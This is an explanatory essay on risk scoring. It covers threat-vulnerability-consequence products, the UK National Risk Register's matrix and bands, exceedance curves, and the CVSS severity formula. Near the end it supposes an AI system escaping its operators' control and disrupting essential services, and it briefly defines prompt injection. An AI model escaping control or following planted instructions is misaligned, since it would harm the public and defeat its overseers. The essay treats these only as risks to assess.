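If the analyst had averaged vulnerability and loss over the two conditions as before, the product would have been 0.50 for the station and 0.60 for the office block. But the station's expected loss is almost three times the office block's.

Ezell and colleagues defended a version of the formula whose last factor is the "consequence of a successful attack". In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) repeat the objection that this formula does not account for correlations. The quoted phrase could mean the average loss over successful attacks or the average loss over all conditions. The first reading repairs the formula, so the objection is right only if an assessor enters the average loss over all conditions.

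An agency can make this mistake more likely by assessing each factor separately. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Homeland Security splits its infrastructure analyses into separate assessments of threat, vulnerability and consequence. At the station, a vulnerability team could correctly report 0.5 and a consequence team could correctly report an average of 50, but multiplying their answers would give 25 instead of 37. The teams can avoid this by agreeing on a list of conditions, multiplying the factors within each condition, and then averaging the products.

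### Adding up the scores

Correct risk figures for individual assets may not add up to the risk for a whole system, and Cox includes non-additive scores among his objections. Suppose a town has two pumping stations, either of which can supply it alone. Each has a 10% chance of failing in a year, and the town loses $10 million if both are out at once. An analyst who assesses each station on the assumption that the other is working will find no loss from either, and so a total of zero. The true expected loss is $100,000 a year if the failures are independent and $1 million if the same storms always knock out both.

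The sum can also be too high. If the town needs both stations, and loses $10 million if either or both fail, each station scores $1 million and the total is $2 million. This counts the same interruption twice when both fail. The true figure is $1.9 million if the failures are independent, and $1 million if the stations always fail together.

RAND says that analysts could add expected damage across targets if the risks were independent, but that a nuclear attack on a city, for example, would change the risks to everything within its reach. Independence is a stricter condition than necessary, because expected losses can be added whatever their correlation, as long as each figure counts only the extra damage from that event. But the extra damage depends on what else has failed, so analysts can't calculate it by assessing assets one at a time. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub,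 McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) addresses this with a simple model that estimates the effects of interdependence between assets.

### What the ratings mean

Cox also objects that the numbers for threat, vulnerability and consequence are subjective and ambiguous. RAND's definitions show how much an assessor has to specify. Threat is the probability of one type of attack on one target in a stated period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does a particular kind of damage, so deaths, injuries and property damage each need a separate estimate.

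Without such precision, assessors may multiply factors that describe different events. Suppose a truck bomb at a dam has a 75% chance of wrecking only a gate, costing $10 million, and a 5% chance of breaching the dam, costing $2 billion. The expected loss per attack is $7.5 million + $100 million = $107.5 million. An assessor who defines success as any damage but enters the cost of a breach gets 80% × $2 billion = $1.6 billion, about 15 times the correct figure.

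RAMCAP's stated purpose could encourage this error. *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a page by CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, says the method helps owners avert or reduce the "worst reasonable consequences" of losing an asset. The aim is sensible, but assessors must multiply the worst reasonable loss by the probability of that loss, as with the hospital falls.

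### Whether the product can guide spending

Neither the military's hazard ratings nor even a correct expected loss shows where money will do the most good, because remedies differ in cost and effect. Brown and Cox (2011) complain in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that the formula leaves out this "bang-for-the-buck" information.

RAND concedes that even if New York faces a greater terrorism risk than Des Moines, Iowa, spending in proportion to risk would be wrong if the available measures were more cost-effective in Des Moines. RAND still considers proportional spending the next best approach until someone has measured how well the alternatives work, since places at higher risk probably have more and larger opportunities to reduce it. That reasoning is plausible for a first division of money between cities but less convincing for later rounds, because the most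 effective measures in a high-risk city may already be in place.

The objection applies more to the risk scores than to the methods that use them. In the last step of the 2009 version of RAMCAP, users estimate each remedy's net benefit and benefit-cost ratio. The method in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007) also ends with a benefit-cost analysis. These steps compare expected losses with and without a remedy, so they need a sound estimate of expected loss but don't use it as a priority ranking.

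The Department of Homeland Security sometimes distributed money using weighted indicators instead of the product. In 2004 it gave $675 million to 50 urban areas under a formula that, according to RAND, reportedly gave indicators of population, infrastructure and threat weights of nine, six and three. The National Research Council says that the department's emergency management agency later cut the weight on threat in some grants from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the results would depend less on assumptions about threats. Such weights can change the ranking when factors are added, but not when they are multiplied, because halving one factor then halves every score and leaves the order the same.

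### Correlated risk reductions

Estimating the benefit of each remedy separately may still not identify the best combination. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, compares two common principles: choosing the set of remedies with the greatest overall benefit, and ranking the remedies and working down the list until the money runs out. He argues that they conflict when the remedies' effects are uncertain and correlated.

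Suppose a town expects either severe floods or severe wildfires in the next decade, with equal probability. It is considering three measures that cost $1 million each.

| Measure | Lives saved if floods come | Lives saved if fires come | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation plan | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Levee | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Firebreak | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The town would rather save 50 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 100 or none. If it has $1 million, it should choose the evacuation plan. If it has $2 million, it should choose the levee and the firebreak, which together save 100 lives whatever happens. The evacuation plan and the levee would also save 100 on average, but only 50 if fires came.

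No single priority list is right for both budgets. A list that is right for $1 million must put the evacuation plan first, so the town would also buy the plan with $2 million. Rescoring the other measures after the first purchase doesn't help, because the best pair doesn't include the evacuation plan. The levee and firebreak are valuable together because of their negative correlation, which a score for either one alone can't reflect.

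Cox's argument allows for this aversion to risk because he measures benefit by expected utility, which averages the value a decision-maker places on each outcome. A town that cared only about the average number of lives saved would see no difference between the three measures, or between any two pairs, because correlation doesn't affect the average total when the benefits add up.

But benefits often overlap, and then a list can fail even for someone who cares only about expected loss. Suppose exactly one of ten equally likely faults will strike a water plant, and all would cause the same loss. Three equally expensive measures prevent different faults:

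- Measure X prevents faults 3 to 8.
- Measure Y prevents faults 1 to 5.
- Measure Z prevents faults 6 to 10.

X is the best single measure because it prevents six faults, but again it isn't part of the best pair. Y and Z together prevent all ten faults, while X with either of them prevents only eight.

Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which compares whole sets of measures and can spread spending across different uncertainties. It requires much more information than a list. Ten possible measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, and 30 in more than a billion. A computer may be able to search these combinations efficiently, but someone still has to estimate how the measures work together. In 2005 RAND said that neither the methods nor the data existed to judge how well the available measures would reduce terrorism risk. Brashear and colleagues mention that ASME later studied whether financial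 portfolio techniques could guide infrastructure investments.

Ranking measures by risk reduction per dollar may therefore be a reasonable approximation when they are small, address unrelated hazards, and have benefits that add up. It is least suitable for choosing among several defences against the same event.

### What the defenders and critics concede

The product is correct as a conditional calculation, but treating it this way loses much of the formula's simplicity. Analysts can no longer multiply three averages that different teams prepared separately. They need to know how an attack's chance of success varies with conditions and how much damage successful attacks do under each set of conditions.

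The critics should concede more about the arithmetic. Brown and Cox write that the formula omits correlations that can reverse its rankings. The two-site example supports this for unconditional averages, but the conditional formula ranks the same sites correctly. When Ezell objected to their use of toy examples, Brown and Cox replied that a single counterexample disproves a general claim. It does disprove the claim that the product always ranks risks correctly, but it doesn't show how often real rankings are wrong, which depends on how strongly the factors vary together at actual sites.

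The National Research Council took a position between the two, calling risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence "a philosophically suitable framework" but multiplying the three "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The framework assumes only that risk depends on the three factors, so analysts can accept it without multiplying them. The committee conceded that analysts could, in principle, estimate conditional probability distributions and multiply those. It still objected that a choice affecting one factor can also change the others, which a simple product can't represent. In terrorism, the main example is an attacker who watches the defences and changes plans.

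For natural hazards, the committee judged the department's models to be near the state of the art. In a flood assessment, threat is the yearly probability of each rate of river flow. Vulnerability covers how high the river rises at that flow and whether the levee holds at that height. Consequence is the distribution of property losses for a flood of that extent. Each factor is already conditional on the one before it, and engineers can check the estimates against records of past floods. Brown and Cox agree that traditional probability models suit hazards such as earthquakes and tornadoes.

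Floods can also involve the feedback that worries the committee. As it notes in its summary of flood risk, better protection encourages building on the flood plain and so increases the damage. Suppose a stronger levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 1%, and the flood would have cost $100 million. An analyst who changes only the probability predicts that the expected loss will fall from $2 million to $1 million a year. But if new building behind the levee raises the cost of a flood to $250 million, the expected loss rises to $2.5 million a year. Multiplying probability by cost gives the correct expected loss both before and after the levee is strengthened, but an analyst can't predict the later loss without knowing how people will respond.

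## The United Kingdom's National Risk Register

The United Kingdom's National Risk Register represents river flooding by one scenario, with one likelihood and one impact, whereas the flood models that the National Research Council praised cover every rate of river flow and the damage each would do. The government publishes the register for emergency planners, businesses and charities as the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks.

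### From a spread of outcomes to one point

A pandemic might make 5% of the population ill, or 50%. To compare risks whose severity can vary this much, the government has the department responsible for each one describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. According to an internal method paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, the scenario must be "challenging yet plausible", rest on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, and have at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of occurring. Using the same kind of scenario for every risk prevents departments from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another.

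The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once, within five years for accidents and natural hazards and within two years for malicious acts. For an attack, analysts base this percentage on the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. The department also scores the harm from 0 to 5 in each of seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. It combines these scores into one impact score, and panels of outside experts challenge the result. The government then plots the risk on a five-by-five matrix.

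The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) gives these bands, with deaths and economic cost as examples of impact.

| Level | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
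| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition has the same likelihood bands, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a moderate impact still means up to 200 deaths. The top likelihood level starts at only 25% because the register deals with relatively unlikely events. In its pandemic scenario, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. The government rates this scenario 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and doesn't separately rate a milder, more probable pandemic.

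The matrix that compares all the register's risks plots each one as a single point. It leaves out the uncertainty ranges, which the individual entries show as lines extending from the point. These ranges can be wide. One new entry in 2026 is a mass failure of IT systems like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the likelihood of such a failure could be anywhere from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact anywhere from moderate to catastrophic, but the matrix places it in one cell, at level 4 on both axes. If economic cost alone determined the impact, the expected loss could be as low as £1 million (1% of £100 million) or higher than £2.5 billion (25% of £10 billion).

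Further analysis can also change a risk's position on the matrix a great deal. Between 2025 and 2026, the government moved the failure of the water supply from the lowest impact row to the highest because it had found much more serious effects on essential services than it had expected.

### Why evenly spaced levels can be added

The register's bands are better designed than most in that each likelihood band between the first and the last spans a factor of five, as do the bands for deaths. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* explains that non-linear scales allow risks of very different sizes to fit on one matrix. The equal ratios also allow users to add the level numbers, as they do in the maritime index.

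E. S. Levine made the case for such scales in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). On logarithmic axes, the curves of equal risk in Cox's argument become straight lines, because taking logarithms of *f* = *c*/*s* gives

log *f* = log *c* − log *s*

If every band covers the same ratio, each line passes diagonally from cell to cell. Cells on the same diagonal then represent similar risks, and each cell's two level numbers add up to the same total. Three cells from the register's matrix illustrate this, using the middle of each band (the geometric mean of its bottom and top values).

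| Likelihood level | Impact level | Likelihood | Deaths | Expected deaths | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 11.2% | 18 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.24% | 89 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.447% | 447 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

All three risks have the same expected deaths and the same sum of levels, but multiplying the levels makes the middle one look worse. Each extra point in the sum multiplies the expected deaths by five.

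The sum is still approximate, because the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 25. A 1% chance of 41 deaths has a sum of 6 and an expected loss of 0.41 deaths, while a 5% chance of 40 deaths could have a sum of 5 and an expected loss of 2 deaths. But sums that differ by at least two always rank the risks correctly, provided every band involved has an upper and a lower limit, which no scheme with arbitrary ranks can guarantee.

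The government does not publish a sum or a product for each risk. It draws the matrix's boxes larger at higher levels to show that they cover wider ranges. Sutherland and colleagues tested this design and found that it hardly improved people's answers. Local bodies go further in using a risk's position on the matrix to set its priority. For example, the Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same likelihood bands and sorts its cells into four ratings, from Low to Critical.

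### Where the bands still fail

The bands for economic cost rise by a factor of ten, as do the bands in one method for frontier AI, so moving up one cost band raises expected loss more than moving up one likelihood band. Two risks whose likelihood and impact scores both sum to 6 can therefore have different expected losses. Using the middle of each band, the expected loss is about £3.5 million for a risk with likelihood 4 and a cost in the tens of millions, and about £14 million for a risk with likelihood 2 and a cost in the billions.

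If all harms at the top of a level are equally bad, the bands for deaths and costs imply a monetary value per death that changes between levels. At the top of level 1, eight deaths are equivalent to £10 million, or £1.25 million each. At the top of level 4, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to £10 billion, or £10 million each. This eightfold difference is probably unintended.

A more serious problem is that the top impact band has no upper limit. For casualties, which include people who fall ill, that band starts at 2,000. The pandemic scenario could make more than 34 million of the UK's roughly 69 million people ill. If the scale continued, with each band starting at five times the previous one, the pandemic would reach level 11. Instead it scores 5, the same as an accident that injured 3,000 people.

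An open band also removes the guarantee about sums. A 0.15% chance of 500,000 deaths scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, a sum of 6, and its expected loss is 750 deaths. A 20% chance of 900 deaths has a higher sum, 8, but a lower expected loss, 180 deaths. The lowest likelihood band causes a similar problem, because it spans a factor of 200 even if it stops at the 1-in-100,000 cut-off in the internal paper.

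The likelihood axis also combines two periods, two years for malicious threats and five years for non-malicious risks. A cyber attack with a 4.5% chance of happening within two years is at level 3. If its yearly chance stays the same, it has about an 11% chance of happening within five years. An accident with that five-year chance is at level 4, although the two are equally likely in any given year. The government uses the shorter period because malicious threats change more quickly. That is a good reason to revise the estimates more often, but analysts could still convert them to yearly rates before plotting them.

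Combining scores creates further errors. The 2015 method in the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* calculated overall impact as the mean of five scores from 0 to 5. A disaster that scored 5 for deaths and 0 for everything else would get 1 overall, lower than the 2 given to a disaster that scored 2 throughout. In the 2026 edition, the most severe consequences drive the impact score, which removes that anomaly. But if the worst area alone sets the score, a disaster that is catastrophic in one area gets the same 5 as one that is catastrophic in all seven.

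In the 2025 edition, the UK government groups sensitive risks to protect secret or commercial information, and it still places each group at the average of its members' scores. Suppose a group contains one attack that would cost £30 million (level 2) and another that would cost £3 billion (level 4). The average level is 3, for losses in the hundreds of millions, but the average cost is about £1.5 billion, which belongs in level 4. Averaging the levels amounts to averaging the logarithms of the costs, which gives too little weight to the largest losses.

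### Equal products, different tails

Even with perfect bands, two numbers cannot describe a whole range of outcomes, and their product describes it even less well. For example, a 1-in-10 chance of 10 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths both have an expected loss of one death.

On the register's scales, the first risk has likelihood 4 and impact 2, and the second has likelihood 1 and impact 5. Both pairs add up to 6, which happens to match the risks' equal expected losses. The bottom likelihood band makes the second risk look more probable than it is, and the top impact band makes it look less deadly, but the two errors nearly cancel.

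The risks differ in their tails, the rare outcomes at the far end of the range. The first can kill at most 10 people, which ordinary hospitals and ambulance services can cope with, but the second would overwhelm them if it happened. If the country faced 100 independent risks of the first kind, between 40 and 160 people would usually die in each period. With 100 of the second kind, nobody would die in 999 periods out of 1,000. Officials who had seen no deaths for decades could easily conclude that the second kind of risk was negligible, even though its expected loss was as large as the first's.

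### Typical losses and average losses

The choice of scenario matters most when losses vary widely. A common model for such losses is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Let *m* be the median, the value that half of events exceed, and let σ be the standard deviation of the loss's natural logarithm. The loss is then *m* × exp(σ*Z*), where *Z* follows the standard bell curve.

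To find the average of exp(σ*Z*), an analyst multiplies it by the bell curve's density, which is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), and adds up over all values of *z*. The combined exponent is

σ*z* − *z*²/2 = σ²/2 − (*z* − σ)²/2

The last term describes a bell curve of the same shape, centred on σ instead of zero, so its total area is still one. This leaves

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

The mean is about 1.13 times the median when σ is 0.5, 1.65 times when σ is 1, about 7.4 times when σ is 2, and about 90 times when σ is 3.

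Suppose a type of cyber attack has a median cost of £100 million and σ is 2. About 95% of attacks would cost between £2 million and £5 billion. The average cost would be £739 million, although 84% of attacks would cost less. An assessor who enters the median cost would therefore understate the expected loss by a factor of 7.4, even if the probability is correct.

A reasonable worst case avoids that mistake but doesn't give the average cost either. If the department chooses a cost that only one attack in 20 would exceed, the figure is about £2.7 billion. Multiplying this by the probability of any attack overstates the expected loss by a factor of 3.6. Multiplying it by the probability of an attack that costs more than this, which is one-twentieth as high, understates the expected loss by a factor of 5.5. Attacks that cost more than £2.7 billion account for 64% of the average cost, but the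 department may exclude them as highly unlikely.

### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows much more of the range. For each size of loss, it gives the probability of a loss at least that large within a stated period. A scenario and its likelihood are one point on the curve if the likelihood means the chance of an event at least as bad as the scenario. That is the natural reading, since an event would almost never match the scenario in every detail.

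Two hazards can have the same point but very different curves. To keep this example simple, each invented hazard can kill only the numbers of people listed.

| Number of deaths | Chance of at least that many from hazard A | From hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0.1% |

If the department chose the 100-death scenario for both, they would share a cell, with likelihood 3 and impact 3. Hazard A has an expected loss of 2% × 100 = 2 deaths. For hazard B, the chance of exactly 10 deaths is 20% − 2% = 18%, and the other outcomes follow in the same way:

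18% × 10 + 1.5% × 100 + 0.4% × 1,000 + 0.1% × 10,000 = 17.3 deaths

Hazard B is almost nine times as bad, and 10 of its 17.3 expected deaths come from the outcome with a 0.1% chance. Its position also depends heavily on which scenario the department finds reasonable. The four rows would put it at likelihood 4 and impact 2, 3 and 3, 2 and 4, or 1 and 5, a range that runs nearly from one corner of the matrix to the opposite one.

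When losses can't be negative, multiplying one scenario's likelihood by its loss never overstates the expected loss. The expected loss equals the area under the curve, and the product is the area of a rectangle that fits under that curve. For hazard B, the four possible products are 2, 2, 5 and 10 deaths, all below the expected loss of 17.3.

Exceedance curves require more estimates than a matrix does. Engineers can draw much of the curve for river flooding from records, but for a new kind of cyber attack they would have to rely on judgement, especially about the extremes. Three or four scenarios of different severity would still give a planner more information than a single scenario, and wide margins on the curve would show where evidence is lacking.

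### Outside criticism and the government's changes

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the government's method for its secrecy, its horizon of only two years, and its neglect of unlikely catastrophes and of risks that trigger one another. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office, recommended considering a broader range of scenarios for each risk and paying more attention to how risks interact.

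The government has since changed much of the method. It lengthened the assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, set up groups of internal and external experts to review impacts, and began updating risks whenever new evidence appears instead of in one large exercise. It describes the 2026 register as "transparent by default". Its pandemic scenario assumed an influenza-like illness before 2023 and now allows for an unknown pathogen. The government lists "multiple and varied scenarios" among its lessons from Covid-19.

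The published register applies that last change to only a few risks. Only eight of the 95 risks in 2026 are additional scenarios linked to another entry, and most of these separate different hazards, such as coastal, river and surface-water flooding. A few entries show the same hazard at different severities. The government plots a national power failure two rows above a regional one, and treats larger, medium and smaller attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as separate risks. Doing the same for pandemics and cyber attacks would give readers a rough exceedance curve for each.

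In *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) said that the government encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. The matrix plots each risk as a separate point, so it cannot show what they find, including any covariance between two risks.

The government keeps the matrix because using one scale for all risks permits like-for-like comparison and helps people see the whole range at once. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* stresses that the register is a tool for planning rather than prediction. The register's scenarios are meant to represent consequences common to many risks, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so that planners can build capabilities that work whatever the cause.

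A severe scenario is more useful for planning than an average. A hospital can work out how many beds it would need if 1,000 people were injured, but it can't prepare for 17.3 expected deaths. This is a better defence of the scenarios than of the matrix. A planner deciding how many beds to provide needs the description of the emergency, while its position on the matrix matters mainly to someone comparing it with other emergencies. The government itself makes such comparisons in its guide, which lists the country's most significant risks "based on likelihood and impact".

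### Artificial intelligence as a chronic risk

AI has no cell of its own on the matrix. The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. AI first appeared in the register in 2023, when Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that it was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). In July 2026 Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the new edition to Parliament and said the speed of AI's evolution demanded attention.

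The UK government assesses long-term challenges separately in its *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 of them in seven themes and places the use and capability of AI under technology and cybersecurity. It relies on methods for exploring possible futures and the connections between systems because the government considers the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective for enduring, systemic challenges. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) takes a similar approach. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the five scenarios range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to rapid progress with strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks. A policy maker can test a plan against all five without first deciding which is the reasonable worst case.

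The division between acute and chronic risks suits gradual changes better than sudden ones. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and disrupted essential services, the government would face a distinct event that needed an emergency response, which is how it defines an acute risk. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that they were part of a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and that the National Risk Register treated AI as a chronic risk.

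AI can still affect the matrix indirectly. Departments must show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, and the UK government notes that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The likelihood bands may hide even a large effect. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 1.2% to 4.8%, the expected loss would quadruple, but the attack would stay at likelihood level 3.

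## Scoring software flaws and AI agents: CVSS and AIVSS

Many cyber attacks exploit flaws in software, and organisations often know of more flaws than they can fix at once. Most organisations decide which to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, has maintained CVSS since 2005. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) describe and test version 3.1 in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a report for the American standards institute NIST.

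### Eight ratings and one formula

An analyst gives each flaw eight ratings. Seven of them have numbers attached, and the eighth, scope, determines which version of the formula applies.

| Rating | Levels and numbers |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Internet 0.85, nearby network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, ordinary user 0.62, administrator 0.27 |
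| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Unchanged, or changed if the damage crosses a security boundary |
| Loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), rated separately | Total 0.56, some 0.22, none 0 |

The levels allow 2,592 combinations, called vectors. If the scope is unchanged, the formula is

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

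score = exploitability + impact, rounded up to the next tenth, with a maximum of 10

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope changes, the formula uses higher numbers for some privilege levels, switches to an impact equation with a term raised to the 15th power, and applies an extra multiplier.

Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in widely used encryption software, let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory. It gets the worst rating for all four exploitability factors and for confidentiality, but it does not affect integrity or availability.

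exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1] = 3.60

The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. Manion (2017) gives the same score in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University. CVSS rates scores of 0.1 to 3.9 Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 or more Critical, so Heartbleed's severity is High.

Like the risk priority number, this formula multiplies numbers attached to ordered levels, and changing those numbers can reverse a ranking. A flaw that lets anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it scores 7.8, above Heartbleed. If the number for a local attack were 0.40 instead of 0.55, the levels would stay in the same order, but this flaw would score 7.3 and fall below Heartbleed. The choice affects many real flaws, since more than 7,600 of the 73,446 that the US National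 Vulnerability Database had scored with version 3.1 by January 2021 had the same vector as one of these two.

The dominance rule covers about a tenth of all pairs of vectors, an even smaller share than in failure analysis. There are 2,592 vectors and 101 possible scores, an average of about 26 vectors per score if every score is used.

### The Carnegie Mellon critique

The numbers came from fitting a formula to expert opinion. In 2014 and 2015, the group that maintains CVSS described a sample of real flaws, sorted them into five severity levels, and hired mathematicians to find a formula that would put each flaw in the right range of scores. No formula they found did this perfectly, so the specification states an "acceptable deviation" of 0.5 points, the furthest that any flaw in the sample fell outside its intended range. The group did not publish enough information for anyone else to repeat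 the exercise.

In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and a 2021 journal article, Jonathan Spring, Art Manion and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon objected that the CVSS formula turns ordered categories into quantities without justifying the numbers or the equation that combines them. Mell and colleagues, summarising the later article, say this amounts to claims such as "faster + fastest = 6". The numbers also weigh unrelated things against each other, such as how difficult an attack is and how much confidential data it exposes.

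The critics' other main complaint was that organisations treat severity as if it were risk. Manion, who contributed to CVSS, had argued in his slides that risk depends most on the possible loss, then on the threat, and least on the vulnerability. The base score, which most people use, describes only the vulnerability, so it doesn't show whether the flawed software manages a hospital's patient records or a canteen menu.

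Other parts of CVSS can adjust the base score for threats and local conditions, which can change scores substantially. Manion reports version 2 scores for flaws that his organisation had assessed. The base score rated 47% of them High and 8% Low, but after analysts adjusted for the threat and the environment, 8% were High and 62% were Low. This shows how much the base score leaves out, but not that the adjusted scores were right. Manion considered the threat adjustment "broken" because its default value is the same as the value for a flaw that a worm is already exploiting. Even a flaw with only a demonstration attack keeps 94% of its score, so Heartbleed's score would drop only from 7.5 to 7.1.

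### A test against expert opinion

The NIST report responds to the first complaint. Its second author, Jonathan Spring, also led the critique. Mell and colleagues agree that this kind of arithmetic is invalid in most cases and that nobody has justified the formula's form. They argue that the formula can still serve as an "opaque box" if it ranks flaws as experts would, and they test whether it does.

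They chose the 66 vectors that occurred most often in the US database, which covered 90% of its scored flaws. Twelve members of the group that maintains CVSS then ranked them. A program showed each expert two vectors at a time, and the expert compared their severity on a five-point scale from "much less severe" through "equally severe" to "much more severe". The experts were to rely on their own opinion and ignore existing CVSS scores. They took 3.5 hours on average.

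Any two experts disagreed on about 22.5% of pairs and chose opposite orders on 14.4%. One expert had answered everything backwards, which the researchers noticed and corrected. Another, who had finished in 43 minutes, repeated the exercise and disagreed with his or her own first answers on 27.9% of pairs.

The researchers combined the 12 rankings by vote. For example, if four experts ranked one vector higher, four ranked it lower and two called the pair equal, the pair counted as equal. They added the comparisons to a single ranking, starting with those with the strongest support, and discarded the 6.1% that contradicted comparisons already included. The final ranking sorted the 66 vectors into 16 severity levels.

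The experts had ordered the vectors but not scored them, so the researchers looked for scores that followed that order and were as close as possible to the existing CVSS scores. Suppose the experts put three vectors in one group, and CVSS gives them 7.4, 7.5 and 7.8. A consistent system must give all three the same score. The closest choice is the median, 7.5, which differs from the existing scores by 0.1, 0 and 0.3.

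On average, the real scores were 0.13 points from the closest scores consistent with the experts' ranking, and the largest distance was 0.40. Sixty-five of the 66 vectors were in the right severity band. The other scored 6.8 (Medium), but the experts' ranking implied 7.2 (High), so the acceptable deviation was 0.2, better than the 0.5 in the specification.

The two headline distances come from different sets of consistent scores, one chosen to minimise the average distance and the other to minimise the largest. The first set has a largest distance of 0.70, and the second has an average of 0.17. Leaving out one expert at a time again gave an average distance of 0.13 but raised the largest distance to 0.52 on average. These differences don't change the conclusion that CVSS 3.1 closely matches its maintainers' collective ranking of common flaws.

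### What agreement with experts can justify

Because the researchers derived the consistent scores from CVSS's own scores, the small distances are evidence for the order of the scores but not for their spacing. Mell and colleagues accept this limit and defend the arithmetic only for ranking flaws. The test doesn't support averaging the scores or putting them into another formula.

The test also covered only 66 vectors, less than 3% of those with a score above zero. The other 2,430 are rarer, but ranking them is the main reason to have a formula, since the experts' ranking could replace it for the 66. The researchers also did not test a simpler formula on the same rankings, which would have shown how demanding the test was. The experts were the system's own maintainers, so they were the right people to show whether the formula expresses the maintainers' views, but years of working with CVSS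 may have shaped those views.

None of this shows that higher-scoring flaws cause more harm, because the 12 experts compared descriptions of flaws, not records of attacks. Manion says that CVSS can't predict which flaws attackers will exploit. He considers patching by base score a bad investment, and cites work by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci in support. CVSS claims to measure severity, so a high score for a flaw that nobody exploits can still be correct, but it isn't a good reason to fix that flaw first.

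Expert opinion and recorded harm can differ widely. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on large language models. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the latest list weighted practitioners' votes at 75% and data from 6,639 recorded incidents at 25%. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads, came first on the list despite few recorded incidents.

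OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to companies' efforts to block prompt injection. That may be right, in which case incident counts are not a neutral measure of severity either. A fair test of a severity score would have to account for how well organisations defended themselves against each flaw.

### CVSS 4.0 and expert-ordered groups

FIRST published CVSS version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. The new version removed the scope rating and rates damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. It also dropped the formula. According to FIRST's specification, the designers sorted all possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare vectors representing the groups, and used the answers to rank the groups from least to most severe. Experts also decided where in this ranking each severity band should begin. The designers then spread the groups in each band over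 the scores available in that band.

A version 4.0 score is therefore much closer to a rank than to a measured quantity. Within each group, some arithmetic still separates milder vectors from more severe ones, through a small adjustment based on the number of steps between ratings. But the main ordering no longer depends on numbers such as 0.55 for a local attack, and this change addresses much of the first Carnegie Mellon complaint.

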